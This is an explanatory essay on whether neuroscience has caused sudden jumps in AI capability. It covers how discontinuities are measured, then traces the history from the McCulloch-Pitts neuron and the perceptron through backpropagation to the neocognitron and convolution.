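# Has Neuroscience Ever Produced Sudden Jumps in Machine Capability?

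## How to measure a jump and trace an idea to the brain

Neuroscience is the study of brains and nervous systems. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do things people and animals need a brain to do, such as recognising a face or playing a game. Researchers in the two fields have exchanged ideas since 1943, when a neurophysiologist and a logician published a mathematical model of the nerve cell. Engineers still use the words "neuron", "attention" and "memory" to describe their programs.

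Researchers disagree about how much this trade has mattered. Some expect the next large advance in AI to come from a discovery about the brain, perhaps with little warning. Others attribute most progress to scaling, which means improving a known method by giving it more computation, data and parameters. Both sides cite history, but they use "breakthrough" and "brain-inspired" so loosely that the same episode can support either view. Both terms need stricter definitions before the history can help settle the disagreement.

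### Networks, weights and benchmarks

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a connection weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. For example, if a unit receives 1 and 3 through connections with weights 0.5 and −0.2, the sum is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. If the unit is designed to replace negative sums with zero, it passes on 0. A single unit can do very little, but a network with billions of weights can translate Portuguese if the weights have the right values.

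Training sets those values automatically. The network starts with random weights and produces an answer to an example. The training program compares that answer with the right one, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and moves on to the next example, often many millions of times. Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate how each weight should change. Researchers measure a network's size in parameters, nearly all of which are connection weights, and the amount of training in "compute", the total arithmetic performed. The architecture is the layout of units and connections. A finding about the brain could influence the design of the units, the architecture or the training rule, which are very different kinds of borrowing.

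A benchmark is a fixed test with a score, which lets researchers compare programs from different years. In the annual ImageNet contest, for instance, programs labelled photographs and the organisers counted the share they got wrong. In the first two years, 2010 and 2011, every team mislabelled at least a quarter. Benchmarks are the main evidence for almost any claim about a jump, but they are imperfect because developers can tune a program to a test without making it much better at anything else.

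### Counting in years

The research group AI Impacts has done the most systematic work on sudden technological progress, because it wanted to know whether AI might leap ahead. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as "abrupt progress far above what one would have expected by extrapolation" and measures it in years. The size is the time the past trend would have needed to reach the new result, minus the time that actually passed. A discontinuity of ten years or more is moderate, and one of a hundred or more is large. The group also calls a discontinuity "robust" when a researcher judges by eye that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to lie well outside any plausible continuation of it.

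In an invented example, the best program on a test gets 60% of the questions wrong in 2000 and 50% in 2005, so errors fall by 2 percentage points a year. In 2008 a new program gets only 14% wrong. That 36-point gain would have taken 18 years at the old rate but took three, so the discontinuity is 15 years. Because the method subtracts the time that actually passed, it counts no discontinuity if a field makes no progress for a century and then catches up with its old trend overnight.

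Percentage points are a doubtful ruler, though. Going from 50% wrong to 49% is usually easy, while going from 2% to 1% means getting rid of half the remaining mistakes. A logarithmic scale treats every halving of the error as an equal step. A reciprocal scale counts how many questions the program gets through per mistake, and so gives still more credit for gains near perfection. Here are the same three data points on each scale:

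| Scale | Pace, 2000–2005 | Gain, 2005–2008 | Time needed at old pace | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers | 2 points a year | 36 points | 18 years | 15 years |
| Logarithm of the error | 0.053 halvings a year | 1.84 halvings | 35 years | 32 years |
| Reciprocal (questions per mistake) | 0.067 a year | 5.14 | 77 years | 74 years |

The jump grew fivefold although no program changed. The choice of scale has also led people to opposite conclusions about real fields. In *more on progress in image recognition* (2017), a blogger who had called image recognition "slowing down" retracted the claim after deciding that the logarithm of the error rate was the better measure. Accuracy cannot pass 100%, so the raw score must flatten even if the field is doing well. The scale mattered less for AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on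 historic trends in image recognition* puts it 3, 4 or 6 years ahead of the past trend, which covered only two years.

When the past trend is short, a small change in one data point can greatly change the size of a discontinuity. If only the oldest figure in the invented test changes, from 60% to 64%, the old pace becomes 2.8 points a year and the discontinuity falls to 9.9 years, just under the threshold. If that figure is 56% instead, the discontinuity is 27 years. A different set of test questions might easily move the figure four points either way. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets a very low minimum of two earlier data points for scoring a result.

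The choice of trend curve can matter even more. The steamship Great Eastern of the 1850s was about 400 years ahead of its time if one expects ship sizes to grow exponentially. Its lead shrinks to 11 or 13 years on a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date and fits the naval data well. Recent language models present the same difficulty. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, fitted eight shapes of curve to four measures of capability. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with a one-off jump and a slope two to three times steeper once "reasoning" models arrived, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. But several smoothly accelerating curves, which contain no jump, also fitted well.

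### How often technologies jump

Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) reports results for 37 technological trends (her own summary counts 38). Ten events produced robust discontinuities, each equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. They were the Pyramid of Djoser, the Great Eastern, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the intercontinental missile, nuclear weapons and a ceramic superconductor. Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps.

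Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large robust jump. The rate was about one such jump per trend every thousand years. AI Impacts looked for jumps by collecting suggestions of things that had seemed abrupt and then searching for data on them, so the 32% does not represent technology in general. The group therefore calls its figures a loose upper bound. The two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, show no jump of even ten years. Chess progress was so smooth that a single point in 2008, four years ahead of the trend, caught Grace's eye.

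Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, estimated the rate from a Wikipedia list of technologies that had not been compiled with jumps in mind. He took 50 of them, read about each and judged for himself whether it showed a discontinuity. He saw one in 19 of them and a big one in 12, or 24%. If a third of the big ones passed the AI Impacts test, that would leave 4 in 50. Sempere thinks the test excludes too much, though. For example, the fall in book prices after the printing press fails it because there is no clear earlier trend. He admits that his own method tends to include too much, since someone interested in discontinuities will tend to find them. The estimates therefore range from under a tenth of technologies to about a third, using different definitions. Large jumps are uncommon, but not so rare that base rates alone could rule them out for AI.

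The two entries most relevant to neuroscience are those that followed new basic science. Over about a thousand years, chemists had raised the power of explosives per unit of weight from half that of TNT to twice that. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, had around 4,500 times the power of TNT per unit of weight, a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. In superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance when cold enough, the record temperature had risen by 0.41 kelvin a year, and physicists took the accepted theory to rule out anything above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that limit. The next year a related ceramic passed 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate.

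Grace finds the pattern interesting but does not know whether basic science is especially likely to produce jumps or whether there are enough basic discoveries that a couple would land on any such list. By her rough count, the twentieth century had about 70 similarly important discoveries, and she suspects that far fewer led immediately to a new capability. Penicillin is among the 70, and her group found no discontinuity in syphilis treatment or deaths that it had caused. The eight trends closest to basic physics were not especially prone to jumps either. The bomb also required more than a discovery. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 money, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so nobody could have started with a weaker, partly nuclear explosive.

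In her data, fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. For superconductors, the rate rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. This bears on AI because a new idea may matter less for the size of the initial jump than for the rate of progress afterward. Counting how many years ahead of trend the jump was doesn't measure that later rate.

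### A yardstick for a fast field

A jump equal to ten years of progress is a much harder test to meet in AI than in ships. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and by 14 a year afterwards. At the changeover, the new trend line was about 4.7 points above the old one, or roughly nine months of progress at the earlier rate. Even a moderate discontinuity would have required a gap of about 60 points, or ten years at that rate. The entire rise from GPT-4, at 126 in March 2023, to GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists at 166 in September 2026, is 40 points, so it would have fallen short even if it had happened all at once.

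The same thing happens on other measures. The nonprofit evaluator METR tracks the length of software tasks, in human working time, that the best model completes half the time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), that length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Ten years at that rate multiplies it by about 145,000, so a ten-year jump from a model that handles one-hour tasks would require a successor that handles tasks of more than seventy working years. At the recent pace of tenfold a year, given in the title of *METR time horizons now 10x year*, the factor is ten billion. "No discontinuity of ten years" is thus a weak statement about AI, because an advance could astonish everyone and still be smaller than that.

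The alternative is to measure a method's benefit in compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines the compute-equivalent gain as the factor by which compute would have to grow to match the improvement from a new method. To estimate it, researchers train a model with compute C and record its score, then apply the new method at the same C and record the better score. They then estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach that better score. The gain is C′/C, so if the old method needs five times the compute to match the new one, the gain is 5.

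A gain measured this way can be converted back into years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, which is more than a million-fold in ten years. It estimates that the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, brought a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 computing budgets. Three years of growth at 4.1-fold a year multiplies compute by 69, so the Transformer was equivalent to about three years of ordinary growth in compute.

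The figure of 77 is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues trained small networks and extrapolated, and the gain varied with the target error, from 7.9 at an easy target to 29 at a harder one. It also depends on the older method chosen for comparison. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on an arithmetic benchmark may not make a model as useful overall as five times the compute would, because many methods help with only one kind of task.

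It is also hard to tell whether a gain exceeds the usual progress from better algorithms and data, because nobody knows the rate of that progress precisely. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho collects estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year and settles on about tenfold, with a likely range of 2 to 50. On that range, a 77-fold gain equals one to six years of software progress. Even so, compute-equivalent gain is the better tool for most AI methods, because it gives a usable number for advances that the ten-year threshold would record as nothing.

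### What was borrowed, and from whom

Besides measuring the size of a jump in machine capability, we need to establish whether neuroscience contributed to it. Calling a method "inspired by the brain" doesn't establish this, because the phrase can mean almost anything. We can use three questions to separate the strong claims from the weak ones.

Tracing an idea to the brain requires identifying exactly what the engineers borrowed. "Brains learn from experience" is too vague to program, but an engineer can write an equation for a wiring pattern seen under a microscope or a rule for when a connection strengthens. The more of the final design one could have copied straight from the laboratory notes, the stronger the claim that it came from the brain. Identifying the borrowed finding also makes it possible to measure the lag, the years between a finding about the brain and the first machine that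 does something new with it. Without a definite finding, there is no start date, so a writer can make the lag as long or as short as they like.

A method that resembles something in the brain may not have come from neuroscience. An engineer may devise it for practical reasons, and a physiologist may later notice something similar in living tissue. Twenty years later, a textbook can present the two as if the machine had copied the brain. Or both may have taken the idea from a third field, such as mathematics or the psychology of animal learning. Dates help establish where the idea came from, as does what the inventors wrote and cited at the time. Recollections from decades later are weaker evidence.

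The counterfactual contribution of a finding is how much later or weaker an AI method would have been without it. This is separate from the size of the jump, as the Atlantic telegraph shows. Grace thinks the persistence of one promoter, Cyrus Field, may have brought the cable forward by years. If he had given up, somebody else's cable would have produced about as large a jump, only later. A finding about the brain could likewise speed up an advance without making it more sudden. It could also be unnecessary, because people with no interest in brains were already close to finding the same method.

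Evidence on this last question is always indirect. The best evidence is independent invention. Ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much that part contributed, is also useful, but it measures the part's value to the finished machine, not whether someone else would have thought of it. Even as a measure of value it can mislead, because credit for a system does not divide neatly among its parts. When Gundlach and colleagues tested a set of improvements together, the gain was 7.9-fold, while multiplying the separate gains had predicted 21.7-fold.

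### Sudden is not the same as unforeseen

A discontinuity is a departure from a trend line, and it can be predictable. The first intercontinental missile is the clearest example. In 1957 it cut the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes, some 500 years of progress at the previous rate. But an unpowered projectile must travel at thousands of knots to cross an ocean at all, and rockets were improving faster than aircraft. Grace argues that someone who followed both trends could plausibly have predicted the leap.

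A small jump can also surprise experts. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress professionally, expected models to handle software tasks of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, a figure she had already set above the long-run trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she describes how Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours early in the year. That was perhaps six months ahead of the old trend, which is trivial on the AI Impacts scale but was enough to upset a careful forecast. To people who don't follow such measurements, the same advance may have seemed to come without warning. So a claim that nobody foresaw an advance needs evidence of what informed people predicted beforehand, which a graph of past performance doesn't contain.

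## Model neurons and the perceptron, 1943 to 1986

Physiologists in the early 1940s knew a good deal about single nerve cells but little about how large numbers of them work together. A neuron has a cell body and a long fibre, the axon, which meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. If enough signals reach the neuron within about a quarter of a millisecond, it sends an impulse down its axon. The impulse is all-or-none, so a stronger stimulus does not produce a bigger one. Nobody knew of a neuron that would fire in response to a signal at just one synapse, and physiologists still disagreed about how one neuron stops another from firing.

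In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts reduced these facts to five assumptions. A neuron either fires or stays silent. It fires when a fixed number of its synapses are active at once. The only significant delay is at the synapse, so time can advance in equal steps. A single active inhibitory synapse prevents the neuron from firing. The connections between neurons never change.

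A neuron that has one synapse each from neurons A and B, and needs two active synapses to fire, will fire only if A and B both fired one step earlier. It therefore computes "A AND B". If it needs only one active synapse, it computes "A OR B", and if B's synapse is then made inhibitory, it computes "A AND NOT B". McCulloch and Pitts proved that networks of these units can compute any logical combination of their inputs, provided the answer is "false" when every input is silent.

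They illustrated the method with the fact that a cold object feels warm if it touches the skin for only a moment, but cold if it stays there. In their network, the neuron for "heat" fires if the warmth receptor was active one step ago, or if the cold receptor was active three steps ago and silent two steps ago. The neuron for "cold" fires only if the cold receptor was active on both of the last two steps.

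This borrowing was unusually direct, because the threshold and the all-or-none impulse came from physiology. The veto was a guess on a point that experiments had not settled, and McCulloch and Pitts proved that a weaker form of inhibition would give equivalent networks. The model has not held up as a description of the brain. The historian Matthew Cobb calls it "complete rubbish" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*. Even a maggot has a neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs that fires faster the more the animal's body stretches, and a unit limited to "on" and "off" cannot represent that. McCulloch and Pitts themselves made modest claims. They knew that learning changes real nervous systems and showed that a network with fixed wiring could imitate one that changes, but they denied that this was "a factual explanation" of learning.

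People still had to work out the wiring of every such network by hand, so the model first influenced ordinary computers. According to The Transmitter's *NeuroAI*, John von Neumann's 1945 design for the EDVAC, an early computer, included a chapter on whether the machine was sufficiently brain-like and cited only the 1943 paper.

### Hebb's proposal and Rosenblatt's machine

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb suggested that a network might wire itself by strengthening the connection between two neurons when one repeatedly helps to fire the other. Later modellers wrote this as Δw = η·x·y, where Δw is the change in the connection weight, x and y are the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, and η (eta) is a small number that sets the speed of learning. If both neurons are active (x = y = 1), the weight rises by η. If either is silent (0), the weight does not change. The rule does not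 take into account whether the network's answer is right or wrong.

Hebb's idea was still a conjecture when Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, built on it. The US Navy helped to fund his work from 1957. In an article for the laboratory's magazine, Rosenblatt (1958) described the perceptron, a machine that would learn to recognise shapes. He cited Hebb and admitted that the machine's central feature, a lasting gain in strength whenever a unit is active, had no demonstrated counterpart in biology. He added that every theory of learning in the nervous system had to assume something similar. This feature was the part of the perceptron that mattered most for later AI.

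The machine had light sensors, a layer of "association units" with random connections to the sensors, and response units that gave the answer. Rosenblatt modelled this layout on the brain, where he thought connections became increasingly random beyond the first visual area. In the 1958 version, active association units gained strength, and those that favoured the chosen response gained it faster. An experimenter could force the right response during training. Rosenblatt found that without that help, this version ended up giving the same answer to every input.

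The rule that textbooks now call the perceptron rule also uses the error. A single unit with two inputs outputs y = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero, and y = 0 otherwise. The number b, the bias, plays the part of the threshold. If t is the right answer, each example changes the weights as follows:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η(t − y)xᵢ  and  b ← b + η(t − y)

If the answer is right, t − y is zero and nothing changes. If the unit should have fired and didn't, the weights of its active inputs go up, and if it fired wrongly they go down. Suppose the unit has to learn OR, starting with all three numbers at zero and η = 1. The trainer goes repeatedly through the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The unit makes four mistakes:

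| Mistake | Inputs | Sum | Output | Right answer | New w₁, w₂, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

With both weights at 1 and the bias at 0, the four sums are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so every answer is right and learning stops. Rosenblatt proved that if some setting of the weights gives all the right answers, the rule will reach such a setting after a finite number of mistakes.

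### What the machine did and what people expected

Rosenblatt calculated that a perceptron with 100 association units for each of two responses, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would correctly identify a shape from its training set 92% of the time and a new one 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. He simulated perceptrons on an IBM 704 computer and reported that the results agreed with his main predictions. The Mark I, the room-sized machine that followed, took its input from a 20 by 20 grid of photocells. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes footage from the mid-1960s in which a researcher trains it to distinguish men from women, using one switch for the sex and another for "wrong" or "right". The machine misclassifies George Harrison of the Beatles as a woman, presumably because of his hair.

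On 8 July 1958 *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the perceptron, then only an "embryo", to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Five days later the same paper ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". Rosenblatt encouraged some of these expectations. He wrote in his article that a perceptron could in principle read handwriting and obey spoken commands, and he looked ahead to automatic translators, aircraft landing systems and a robot passenger on spacecraft. He also correctly warned readers not to expect practical applications in the immediate future. Machines can now do most of what he listed, but that took several decades.

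Copying the brain may even have held the perceptron back. Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer, built a rival called ADALINE with his student Marcian Hoff. Unlike the perceptron, it had no random layer, and its learning rule reduced the squared error of the sum before the threshold. Yuxi Liu's *Backstory of backpropagation* quotes Widrow recalling a contest in which both machines learned a few patterns. ADALINE kept them, while the perceptron continued running and then lost them all. Widrow had urged Rosenblatt to drop the random layer, and Rosenblatt had answered that the retina was built that way. "I was trying to do some engineering," Widrow said of his own approach. Widrow was a rival recalling the contest decades later, and he allowed that the perceptron might just have been working badly that day. But his learning rule was later used to remove noise from telephone lines and medical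 scans.

*The Perceptron Controversy*, another essay by Liu, attributes the random layer to Rosenblatt's mistaken belief that the eye connects to the visual cortex at random, but his 1958 article does not make this mistake. It describes an orderly map from the retina to the cortex, places the random connections further in, and leaves the map out for simplicity. Soon after the article appeared, physiologists showed that the visual cortex itself is ordered, and this order later became the basis of convolutional networks.

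### What one layer cannot do

"Exclusive or", or XOR, is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. No single unit can compute it, and the proof takes four lines:

- For (0,0) the unit must stay silent, so b ≤ 0.
- For (1,0) it must fire, so w₁ + b > 0.
- For (0,1) it must fire, so w₂ + b > 0.
- For (1,1) it must stay silent, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b is zero or negative, −b is at least zero, and the fourth condition fails. A unit trained on XOR by Rosenblatt's rule will therefore never stop changing its weights.

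Two layers solve the problem easily. One unit computes OR, another computes AND, and a third fires when the first is active and the second is silent. The 1943 theorem already covered this network, but training it was difficult. Training examples give the correct output for the final unit, but not for the hidden units, those between input and output. Rosenblatt usually left his first layer random and trained only the second. He also tried sending error signals back to the hidden units by rules of thumb, which he called "back-propagating" errors, but he had no general method. Widrow and Hoff spent years in the 1960s trying to train hidden units and gave up.

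In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the limits go well beyond XOR. If each association unit receives input from only a small part of the picture, a perceptron cannot determine whether the number of active points is odd or even, or whether a figure is all in one piece. They also guessed that extending the design to more layers would be "sterile". In the usual account, the book stopped research on neural networks for more than a decade.

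That account overstates the book's influence. Schmidhuber's *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) points out that Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, in Soviet Ukraine, had been training networks with many layers since 1965. They added one layer at a time, fitted it by regression and pruned the units that didn't help. In Japan, Shun-ichi Amari proposed in 1967 to train all layers together, and with a student he trained a five-layer network with two trainable layers. Schmidhuber has long quarrelled with other researchers over credit, but the dates are hard to dispute. Olazaran, in *Social Studies of Science*, attributes the book's reputation to the rise of symbolic AI, which programmed machines with explicit rules and was then gaining money and authority. Researchers in that field benefited from regarding the matter as closed. Widrow and Hoff's failure also suggests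 that the lack of a training method had stopped people before the book was published.

### Where backpropagation came from

The missing method was backpropagation, which can be illustrated with the smallest network that has a hidden unit. The network multiplies an input x by a weight u to get the hidden unit's value, h = u·x, then multiplies h by a weight v to get the output, y = v·h. Let x = 2, u = 0.5 and v = 3, so that h = 1 and y = 3, and let the correct output be t = 2. Training aims to reduce the error, ½(y − t)².

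The chain rule of calculus gives the effect of each weight on that error. For v, the effect is (y − t)·h = 1 × 1 = 1. The weight u affects the output only through v, so its effect is (y − t)·v·x = 1 × 3 × 2 = 6. The term (y − t)·v is the output's error carried back through the connection, and it serves as the error signal for the hidden unit, which has no target of its own. Subtracting a hundredth of each effect from the corresponding weight gives v = 2.99 and u = 0.44, and the output falls from 3 to about 2.63. In a deep network, the same calculation runs backward layer by layer, so a single pass gives the effects of all the weights.

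Real networks also put each sum through a curve, and the calculation then multiplies by the slope of that curve. The first generation could not use this method because the all-or-none neuron has a step instead of a curve. The slope of a step is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the correction to u is zero and the hidden unit never learns. Widrow later said that he would have given his eye teeth for something like backpropagation, but that it could not work with his units because they had sharp thresholds.

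None of the mathematics behind backpropagation required knowledge of the brain. Leibniz wrote down the chain rule in 1676. In 1960 Henry Kelley published a forerunner of backpropagation in control theory, the mathematics of steering things such as rockets. A control engineer can work backward from the end of a flight to calculate how a small change in thrust at each moment would alter the outcome. Liu thinks that control theory leads almost inevitably to backpropagation. Seppo Linnainmaa gave the general method in 1970, in a Finnish master's thesis about how rounding errors build up in long computations. Paul Werbos worked out a version in 1971 and by his own account struggled for about a decade to publish it. In 1982 it appeared in print as a way of training neural networks.

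That same year the psychologist David Rumelhart independently rediscovered backpropagation. He started from Widrow and Hoff's rule and tried to extend it to more than one layer. His colleague Geoffrey Hinton at first told him why it would fail, and spent more than a year on a rival method, the Boltzmann machine, which he thought was how the brain must work. When Hinton returned to backpropagation and asked his students to program it, they refused. They said that biological neurons send only bits, so units that pass real numbers to one another were "totally unrealistic". In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* showing that hidden units could learn useful features on their own. Around the same time NETtalk, a network with 18,629 weights, learned to read English text aloud.

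Liu considers bad luck the most likely reason nobody in the first wave found the method, followed by misplaced faith in all-or-none neurons. The cost of computing may also have mattered. In the discussion of *The Perceptron Controversy*, a computer engineer argues that special-purpose hardware for backpropagation would have been unavoidably expensive. Another participant replies that magnetic-core hardware of the 1960s could have updated 10,000 weights 10,000 times a second. At that speed, training a well-known 1990s backgammon network, which took about 20 trillion operations, would have needed a little over two days. Even so, by Schmidhuber's figures, computing became about a thousand times cheaper between 1970 and 1985, so Rumelhart's group could try things that Rosenblatt's could not.

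### Does the brain use it?

In 1989 Francis Crick objected that backpropagation was unlikely to occur in the brain. Impulses travel down an axon in one direction, but the method would require detailed error signals to travel back up it, quickly, from every synapse, and nobody had seen that happen. Stephen Grossberg had made a related complaint in 1987. In the small network above, correcting u requires the value of v, which belongs to a later connection, and the brain has no obvious way to convey the strength of one synapse to another. In *Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, Macpherson, Churchland and colleagues (2021) still found little evidence that backpropagation changes the connections between real neurons.

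Since then, theorists have looked for ways the brain might approximate backpropagation. One proposal, feedback alignment, carries the error back through fixed random weights. In the example, an arbitrary number such as 1.7 would replace v = 3 in the correction to u. The step would be the wrong size but in the right direction, and in larger networks the forward weights tend to align with the random ones during training. In predictive coding, each level of a network predicts the activity of the next and changes its connections according to the local mismatch. In equilibrium propagation, a network settles twice, the second time with its output nudged toward the right answer, and each connection changes according to the difference between the two states. Macpherson and colleagues list these among several candidates.

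If one of them turns out to be right, machines will have helped us discover something about the brain, but that won't change where the 1986 method came from. In Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* (2024), Jay McClelland, who worked with Rumelhart and Hinton, says of the method, "No one ever thought it captured an accurate view of how the brain works."

### How much the brain contributed

The lag was short. A machine learned to tell squares from circles about fifteen years after the model neuron and only nine years after Hebb's book. The jump cannot be measured in years of progress, because no earlier machines had scores on such tasks from which to draw a trend, but it was small in practical terms. Backpropagation, which did make layered networks useful, came 43 years after the model neuron. Kelley and Linnainmaa reached its essentials while working on other things, so neuroscience seems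 to have done almost nothing to bring it about sooner. Neuroscience may even have delayed it, if commitment to the all-or-none neuron slowed the search.

Defenders of neuroscience can answer that without it there would have been no networks to train. The idea that many simple units can learn by adjusting the connections between them came from thinking about brains, and The Transmitter calls it "absolutely central to modern AI". Schmidhuber, however, counts the linear regression of Gauss and Legendre, from around 1800, as the first neural network, because it also fits weights to reduce an error. The arithmetic is the same, but regression had been around for a century and a half without leading anyone to build a machine that learned to see. Linnainmaa had the whole backpropagation algorithm and applied it to rounding errors. The work of Ivakhnenko and Amari can't show whether the idea of learning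 networks would have arisen without neuroscience, because both came after Rosenblatt.

The people who revived the field in the 1980s were also trying to explain minds. McClelland, who had a background in sensory neurophysiology and animal learning, says that recordings from single neurons in cats helped turn him against the rule-based theories of the day, and that he "was never thinking about building an AI". The starting idea came from the brain, and without it learning networks would probably have come later, perhaps much later. But that idea was a general picture, complete by 1949, and no new finding about neurons set off the advance of 1986.

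## From the visual cortex to AlexNet, 1959 to 2012

Rosenblatt gave his perceptron random connections because he thought the brain's wiring became more random beyond the first visual area. In 1958 physiologists had little evidence for or against this. They knew that cells in a cat's retina respond to small round spots of light, and that the signals travel through a relay in the middle of the brain to the visual cortex at the back. They did not know what the cells in the cortex did with those signals.

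### Cells that respond to edges

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, gave the first good answer. They inserted tungsten electrodes into the brains of 24 anaesthetised cats, shone patterns of light into the animals' eyes and played the impulses of single cells over a loudspeaker. At first the cells did not respond to the round spots of light that strongly excite cells in the retina. Then, in 1958, the two researchers slid a glass slide with a black dot on it into the instrument, and a cell "went off like a machine gun", as Hubel put it (quoted in *The life of the cortical column*). The cell had responded to the faint, straight shadow of the slide's edge moving across the retina, not to the dot.

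A cell's receptive field is the patch of retina where light can change how often the cell fires. Hubel and Wiesel studied 45 cells thoroughly, for two to nine hours each. In a typical field, light on a long narrow strip made the cell fire more and light on either side made it fire less, or the other way round. A slit of light that just covered the strip had a strong effect. A spot that covered the whole field had none, because the two influences cancelled out. One cell fired vigorously when shown a vertical slit one degree wide and eight degrees long, but did not respond to a horizontal one.

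Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, sorted a larger sample of 303 cells into two kinds. They called 233 of them "simple", because they could usually predict a cell's response to any shape from a map of its excitatory and inhibitory areas. The other 70, which they called "complex", also needed a line or edge at a particular angle, but its exact position mattered much less. One responded to a horizontal slit almost anywhere in a field three degrees across.

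They suggested that a complex cell gets its input from many simple cells that respond best to the same angle at slightly different positions. The complex cell tends to fire if any of these is active, so it keeps the information about angle but loses some about position. They then speculated that a higher cell, fed by several complex cells, could respond to a whole shape wherever it appeared. The brain would then not need thousands of detectors for each shape, one for every position on the retina. They warned readers not to take their wiring diagrams literally, but a programmer could implement them almost unchanged.

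### The neocognitron

In *Neocognitron* (1980), Kunihiko Fukushima described a neural network that could recognise a pattern even when its position changed. His earlier model, the cognitron, had treated the same letter in two positions as two different letters. Fukushima worked in the research laboratories of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, and hoped that a model that recognised patterns as people do would give clues to how the brain does it.

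The neocognitron alternates layers of S-cells, which correspond to simple cells, with layers of C-cells, which correspond to complex cells. Each S-cell receives input from a 5-by-5 patch of the layer below and responds if the patch contains a particular feature. S-cells are arranged in planes, and all the cells in a plane detect the same feature at different positions. Each C-cell receives input from a group of neighbouring S-cells in one plane and responds if at least one is strongly active, so it continues to respond if the feature moves a little.

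Three such pairs of layers follow an input of 16 by 16 pixels. A cell in the first pair might detect the peak of a letter A. A cell in the second pair might respond to the peak together with the two places where the crossbar meets the sides, if they are in roughly the right arrangement. Each C-cell in the last layer covers the whole picture and responds to one character wherever it appears. Physiologists had not traced the hierarchy that far, so Fukushima extended it by analogy, encouraged by reports of cells in monkeys that responded to triangles or to the silhouette of a monkey's hand.

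The network learned without labels. Whenever Fukushima presented a pattern, the program picked out the most active S-cells, at most one from each plane, and strengthened their active inputs much as Hebb had proposed. It then copied the change to every other cell in the same plane. After he had presented each of the digits 0 to 4 twenty times in random positions, each digit activated its own cell in the last layer, even when it was shifted, moderately distorted or obscured by some noise. The network could also learn all ten digits, but only with careful tuning, and his computer lacked the memory for a larger network.

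### One filter for every position

A plane of S-cells performs an operation close to what mathematicians call a convolution, and the small set of weights it applies everywhere is called a filter. Suppose a picture has 4 by 4 pixels, each dark (0) or bright (1), and the filter has 2 by 2 weights, with −1 for both weights in the left column and 1 for both in the right. At each position, the program multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the four products. The sum is 0 over an evenly lit area, where the products cancel, and 1 + 1 = 2 over a vertical boundary with dark pixels on the left and bright pixels on the right.

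The filter fits into the picture in nine positions, three across and three down. If all four rows of the picture are the same, all three rows of sums are the same as well, so one row of each is enough to show what happens when the boundary moves:

| Row of the picture | Row of sums | Largest sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 1 1 1 | 2 0 0 | 2 |
| 0 0 1 1 | 0 2 0 | 2 |
| 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 2 | 2 |

The 2 moves with the boundary, as activity does in a plane of S-cells. The largest sum stays the same, like the response of a C-cell. Engineers now call this second step, taking the largest sum, pooling. A picture with a dark top half and a bright bottom half gives 0 everywhere, because this filter detects only vertical edges.

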